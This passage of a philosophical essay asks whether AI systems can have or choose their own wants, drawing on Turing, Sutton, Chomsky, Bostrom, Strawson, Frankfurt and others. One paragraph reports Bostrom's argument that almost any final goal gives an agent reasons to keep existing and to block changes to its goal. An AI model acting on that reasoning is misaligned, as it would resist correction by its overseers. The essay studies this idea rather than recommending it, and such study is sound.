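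In a BBC talk the following year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he set a higher standard. He said that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but that they need not know what they are ordering, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. OpenAI's goblins are a good test case because the company rewarded a playful style without realising that it was also rewarding goblins. Turing might have credited the model with originating the habit if he found it interesting, while Lovelace could have answered that the company had ordered it by accident.

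Turing had used the image of a seed differently in 1950, when he asked how anyone could be sure that their original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. If an outside source rules out originality in a machine, it should also rule it out in a person.

### Goals as the missing piece

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, what people who work on language models were missing. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, answered that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton thinks a system without goals merely behaves, and that language models have no goals. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says he already saw goals as central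 in 2003.

Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that predicting tokens does not influence them, and that a real goal has to concern changing the world. He also argued that a language model in conversation cannot find out whether it acted well, whereas a reinforcement learning system can, because the right action is the one that brings reward. He added that an unexpected reply from the user does not change the model's network.

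This describes pretraining better than post-training. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof when someone gives it that goal. He thought mathematics was a special case because it is mostly computation, whereas a system has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world.

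Sutton also isn't puzzled about where goals come from. When Patel asked what the reward would be for a general agent, he answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". The reward for a chess program is winning, and the reward for a squirrel may have to do with nuts. Sutton would add a reward for increasing the agent's understanding of its surroundings.

A system can learn the smaller wants by a method called temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented. The system keeps an estimate, V, of how well things will turn out, and learns from changes in it:

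learning signal = reward + γ × V(after) − V(before),

where γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game. Suppose a program puts its chance of winning at 50% before it takes a knight and at 62% afterwards. If γ is 1, the signal is 0 + 0.62 − 0.50, or 0.12, and the program becomes more likely to make such captures. Sutton thinks the same process keeps people going through the ten years it can take to build a company. The method explains how a player who wants to win comes to want knights, but it takes the wish to win as given.

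In *The Galilean Challenge*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2017) distinguishes the knowledge that allows people to form endless sentences from their use of it, much as knowing arithmetic differs from multiplying two numbers in one's head. Turing and others developed a theory of computation that showed how a finite brain could generate an infinite variety of sentences. Chomsky writes that linguists have since learned a good deal about the system that does this, but that its free creative use "remains a mystery".

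Chomsky takes the problem from Descartes. Ordinary speech suits the circumstances, but the circumstances don't seem to cause it. A woman whose neighbour shows her a new kitchen may praise the tiles, ask what they cost or start talking about her grandmother. Any of these would make sense, and nothing in the kitchen determines which she will say. On Descartes's view, as Chomsky presents it, a machine may be impelled to act but cannot be inclined to, while people are often inclined to act without being impelled. Chomsky extends the mystery to much simpler voluntary acts, such as raising an arm. He quotes the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who write that even here researchers have some idea of the puppet and its strings but "lack insight into the mind of the puppeteer".

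Language models complicate the contrast between people and machines. A prompt makes some replies more probable without determining which one appears, which looks like a mechanical form of being inclined without being impelled. But a random draw then picks the reply, and that is hardly what Descartes meant by free choice. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition also object that building a system that produces human-sounding text doesn't necessarily explain how people decide what to say.

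Neither Sutton nor Chomsky quite holds that the origin of wants is the central problem about intelligence. Sutton thinks intelligence requires goals but almost any goal would do. Chomsky's mystery concerns what a person says or does at a given moment, and it might remain even if we knew where all her wants came from. Sutskever comes closer when he asks how genes could make people care what others think of them, but his question is about brains. Sutton and Chomsky also don't claim to speak for their fields. Sutton told Patel he is content to be out of step with his field, perhaps for decades, and Chomsky writes that modern researchers have widely ignored the challenge he describes.

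### Does a general intelligence have to choose its own ends?

The main argument for treating the problem as central is that a generally intelligent system must sometimes choose what to pursue, and present methods leave this out. The rules of chess give a chess program its aim, but a general system will meet situations in which nobody has specified one. Present methods take every objective from outside, whether from human writing, graders or an engineer's formula for curiosity.

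One reason to doubt that intelligence involves choosing ends at all is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he defends in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a machine could be brilliant at devising ways to count sand without ever considering whether the task was worthwhile.

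He allows some exceptions, but neither of these affects the sand counter: a very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the sand counter could learn every fact about the world and still have no motive to stop, unless those facts concerned something else it already wanted. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate people without a desire, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent machine might never come to hold them. A machine might also be so unlike a human being that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Critics reply that it is hard to imagine anyone reasoning from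 ends to means without desiring the end. This is a fair objection to the last case, but it doesn't apply to the sand counter, which has a desire.

The answer depends largely on what counts as intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man could still be an excellent planner. Anyone who counts good judgement about ends as part of intelligence will conclude that both the man and the sand counter lack some of it. The premise that a general intelligence must choose its ends is therefore plausible on that broader definition but false on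 Bostrom's.

Even an agent with one fixed goal would have to choose many things that nobody specified. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to keep existing and to prevent changes to that goal, since an agent that still exists and still has the goal is more likely to achieve it. So an agent whose only goal was to count grains of sand would still have reasons to act if it ran out of instructions.

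It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a general intelligence might do better if it wanted several things for their own sake. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird, for example, did better with an added reward for novelty. But this shows only that a variety of motives is useful, not that the agent has to come up with them itself.

### Evolution as an outside source

Present methods do take their basic objectives from outside the machine, but people also got theirs from outside, without choosing them. Bostrom lists motives one might expect in any evolved creature, including an intelligent alien. They concern food, air, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, and in a social species perhaps also group loyalty and reputation.

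Turing drew a similar parallel when he proposed building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause and think of a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. He also suggested teaching the machine by reward and punishment, and noted that this did not assume that the machine had feelings. He had taught one machine a few things this way.

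People also pick up desires from one another. Patel raised anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument with Sutton: nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. Henrich's example is a skill, but tastes and ambitions probably spread the same way. The more they do, the less unusual it is for a language model to get its preferences from human writing.

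A want that an engineer planned doesn't seem any less one's own than a want that came from natural selection, which has no purposes. A child whose parents set out to make her love music may love it as much as one who discovered it by accident.

A better answer is that people acquire new wants throughout their lives, while companies usually keep a network's weights fixed once it is in use. Sutton told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so a worker has to learn on the job what her particular clients like. She could learn her own tastes the same way. A man who moves to the coast at fifty may discover that he loves sailing. A model can keep notes about sailing and act on them, but its weights don't change. Present systems may therefore lack continued learning, though any wants it produced would still have outside causes.

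### Could anyone choose their first preference?

A regress argument suggests that no agent, human or machine, could choose all its own goals. The philosopher Galen Strawson uses it to argue against the idea that people are ultimately responsible for what they do.

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that people act as they do because of how they are, so to be truly responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for how they are. Suppose a woman decides to become more patient. If she decides this for a reason, she must already value something that patience would serve, such as her children's happiness. Strawson calls the values behind a choice "principles of choice". To be truly responsible for the result, she would have to have chosen these principles too, consciously and for reasons. That choice would require earlier principles, which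 she would also have to have chosen, and so on. She could never complete the series, so she must have started from principles she did not choose.

He also makes the argument without the infinite series. Heredity and early experience make people what they are to begin with. People can later try to change themselves, but what moves them to try, and how far they succeed, depend on what they were already like. Random events may change them too, but people are no more responsible for those events than for their genes.

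Strawson accepts that people can change, and denies only that they have the kind of responsibility that could make it just to send them to heaven or hell. Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* objects that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand that responsible people create themselves. The point about preferences doesn't depend on that dispute. If someone adopts a preference for a reason, it seems to rest on an earlier preference. If she acquires it for no reason, it is a matter of luck, like the chance wiring that makes one fly head straight for a stripe.

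Some of Bostrom's examples of agents that deliberately change their final goals fit this pattern. One agent starts to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others will trade with it, and another becomes compassionate because it already wanted to be. In both cases, the agent adopts the new goal because of one it already had. If every reasoned change of goals works like this, a machine that cannot choose its first goal is no worse off than a person.

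#### Frankfurt, Millgram and Callard

In a 1971 essay on free will, Harry Frankfurt shifted attention from where a desire came from to how its holder regards it. He compared an unwilling addict, who hates his craving and doesn't want it to move him to act, with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is happy to have it. Frankfurt held that a person makes a desire his own by identifying with it, so the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it doesn't belong to the unwilling one, even if they acquired it in the same way.

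Critics asked why the addict's wish to be rid of the craving should count as more his own than the craving, since the wish must have come from somewhere too. Frankfurt later answered that someone can be wholehearted about a desire, with no remaining conflict that would give him reason to question it further. Strawson grants that people identify with most of their character, and notes that a desire can feel alien only against a background of traits that don't. But he denies that this makes them responsible for their character. Frankfurt's test would also be easy to rig in a machine, because a company that trains a model to like hard problems could also train it to be glad that it likes them.

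Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) challenges the regress more directly, arguing that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn other things. Suppose a woman joins a law firm expecting to love the work, is bored by it month after month, and concludes that it isn't worth her time. Her reason is something she noticed while doing the job, and it need not follow from a preference she already had.

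Strawson could correctly reply that her tendency to be bored by contracts came from heredity and upbringing, but a tendency to be bored is not a principle of choice, any more than good eyesight is a belief. On Millgram's account, then, a person can have a reason for acquiring a new preference without deriving it from an earlier one, although this doesn't give the woman control over her starting point. The account also suggests that a machine would need some response to its own activities from which it could learn that a goal was not worth having.

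Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. For example, a student might take a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in it that she can't yet hear, rather than to impress her friends. Callard argues that the student acts on reasons she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later. The outlook of the person she is trying to become would justify her effort, whereas in the regress, the justification has to come from the person she used to be.

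This is a convincing description of how people come to love difficult things. But something must have first drawn the student's attention to music rather than wine, perhaps a friend, a film or a tune she kept hearing. Callard explains how the student can help form her later values. That explanation doesn't require the student to have chosen her first hint of interest, and it seems unlikely that she did.

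### The case that nothing is left over

A deflationist about wants can accept the regress argument and conclude that there is no deep problem. On this view, wants have many ordinary origins, which researchers find one at a time. The goblins came from a reward for playfulness. A reward model's preference for "Freedom" or "Love" was already partly present in the network developers built it from. Some flies walk straighter than others because their nerve fibres happened to grow unevenly. Once researchers have traced what the corpus, the rewards and chance contributed to a preference, the deflationist says, they have fully explained its origin.

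The record so far supports this. The goblins seemed spontaneous until OpenAI found the reward that produced them. Calling a preference spontaneous may therefore mean only that the observer has not yet worked out its cause. Similarly, some biologists once proposed a special vital force to explain what makes matter alive. Later biologists explained digestion, growth and heredity separately, and did not need the force.

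Turing suggested that the mind might turn out the same way. When researchers explain some mental operation mechanically, people say that it wasn't the real mind, only a layer to strip off, like the skin of an onion. If researchers keep stripping off skins, they may reach the real mind, or they may come to a last skin with nothing in it. Turing called this argument one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and didn't claim that it proved anything.

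Deflationists can also explain why the question feels deep. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the far right did not know that position had influenced them. People often can't observe the causes of their own preferences, so they may naturally feel that a want came from nowhere, or from some inner self. A model trained on their writing might describe its wants the same way.

Most of this explanation has yet to be worked out. For example, nobody has traced why language models keep writing about memory. The goblins were an unusually easy case, because OpenAI could search for a word and had the records of its own training. Deflationists can fairly reply that the unexplained preferences still have causes, even if nobody has traced them, and no evidence suggests that these preferences are of a different kind.

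A more serious difficulty is that knowing the causes of a preference isn't enough to predict how they will combine. In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded, and the player still ran past the coin. Sutton told Patel that the usual training method will find a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in the method favours a solution that generalises well when there are several. He may be overstating this, since the preferences that Tice and colleagues trained with stories about well-behaved AI carried over to situations the stories did not cover. But if he is even partly right, someone could have the whole corpus and a record of every reward and still fail to predict which preferences a model would show in a new situation. A theory that reliably made such predictions would be a major discovery, even if it contained no special ingredient.

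Chomsky would object that knowing the mechanisms that produce movement doesn't reveal why a person chooses to move. A deflationist can answer that the choice is itself just the product of more mechanisms. Neither side can prove its case while neuroscientists cannot fully explain how a person raises an arm. But Chomsky's evidence is that nobody has explained free action, which doesn't show that some part of it has no cause.

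### Three problems called "unsolved"

People who call the origin of wants unsolved may be asking why a system has the wants it has, how to build a system that directs itself, or whose wants they are. The argument from general intelligence mixes these questions. Its claim that an intelligent system must choose what to pursue is about how to build one, and its claim that objectives come from outside is about what causes a system's wants. The two claims seem to conflict because of a suspicion that a goal with an outside cause can't really be the machine's own, which is about whose wants they are.

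Tracing causes is an empirical problem. Researchers know roughly how to work on it, although the experiments are expensive and outsiders often lack the necessary base models and training data.

A self-directed agent would need motives that don't run out, unlike the curious agent's, which ran out when it got stuck on the third level of Super Mario Bros. If Sutton is right, it would also have to keep learning while it worked. Engineers could build such an agent without being able to trace any of its wants, since natural selection produced people with no understanding involved. And even if they learned to trace every preference of a chatbot, they still might not know how to make one that finds worthwhile things to do for years.

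Even then, the question of whose preference it is would remain. If engineers traced an assistant's taste for hard problems to a particular reward, they could still disagree about whether the taste belonged to the company, the network, the assistant character or nobody. Experiments can help answer this, for example by showing whether the taste disappears when the network plays a different character. But people also disagree about what ownership requires. A follower of Frankfurt would ask whether the assistant identifies with the taste, while a court might care more about who could have prevented any harm it caused.
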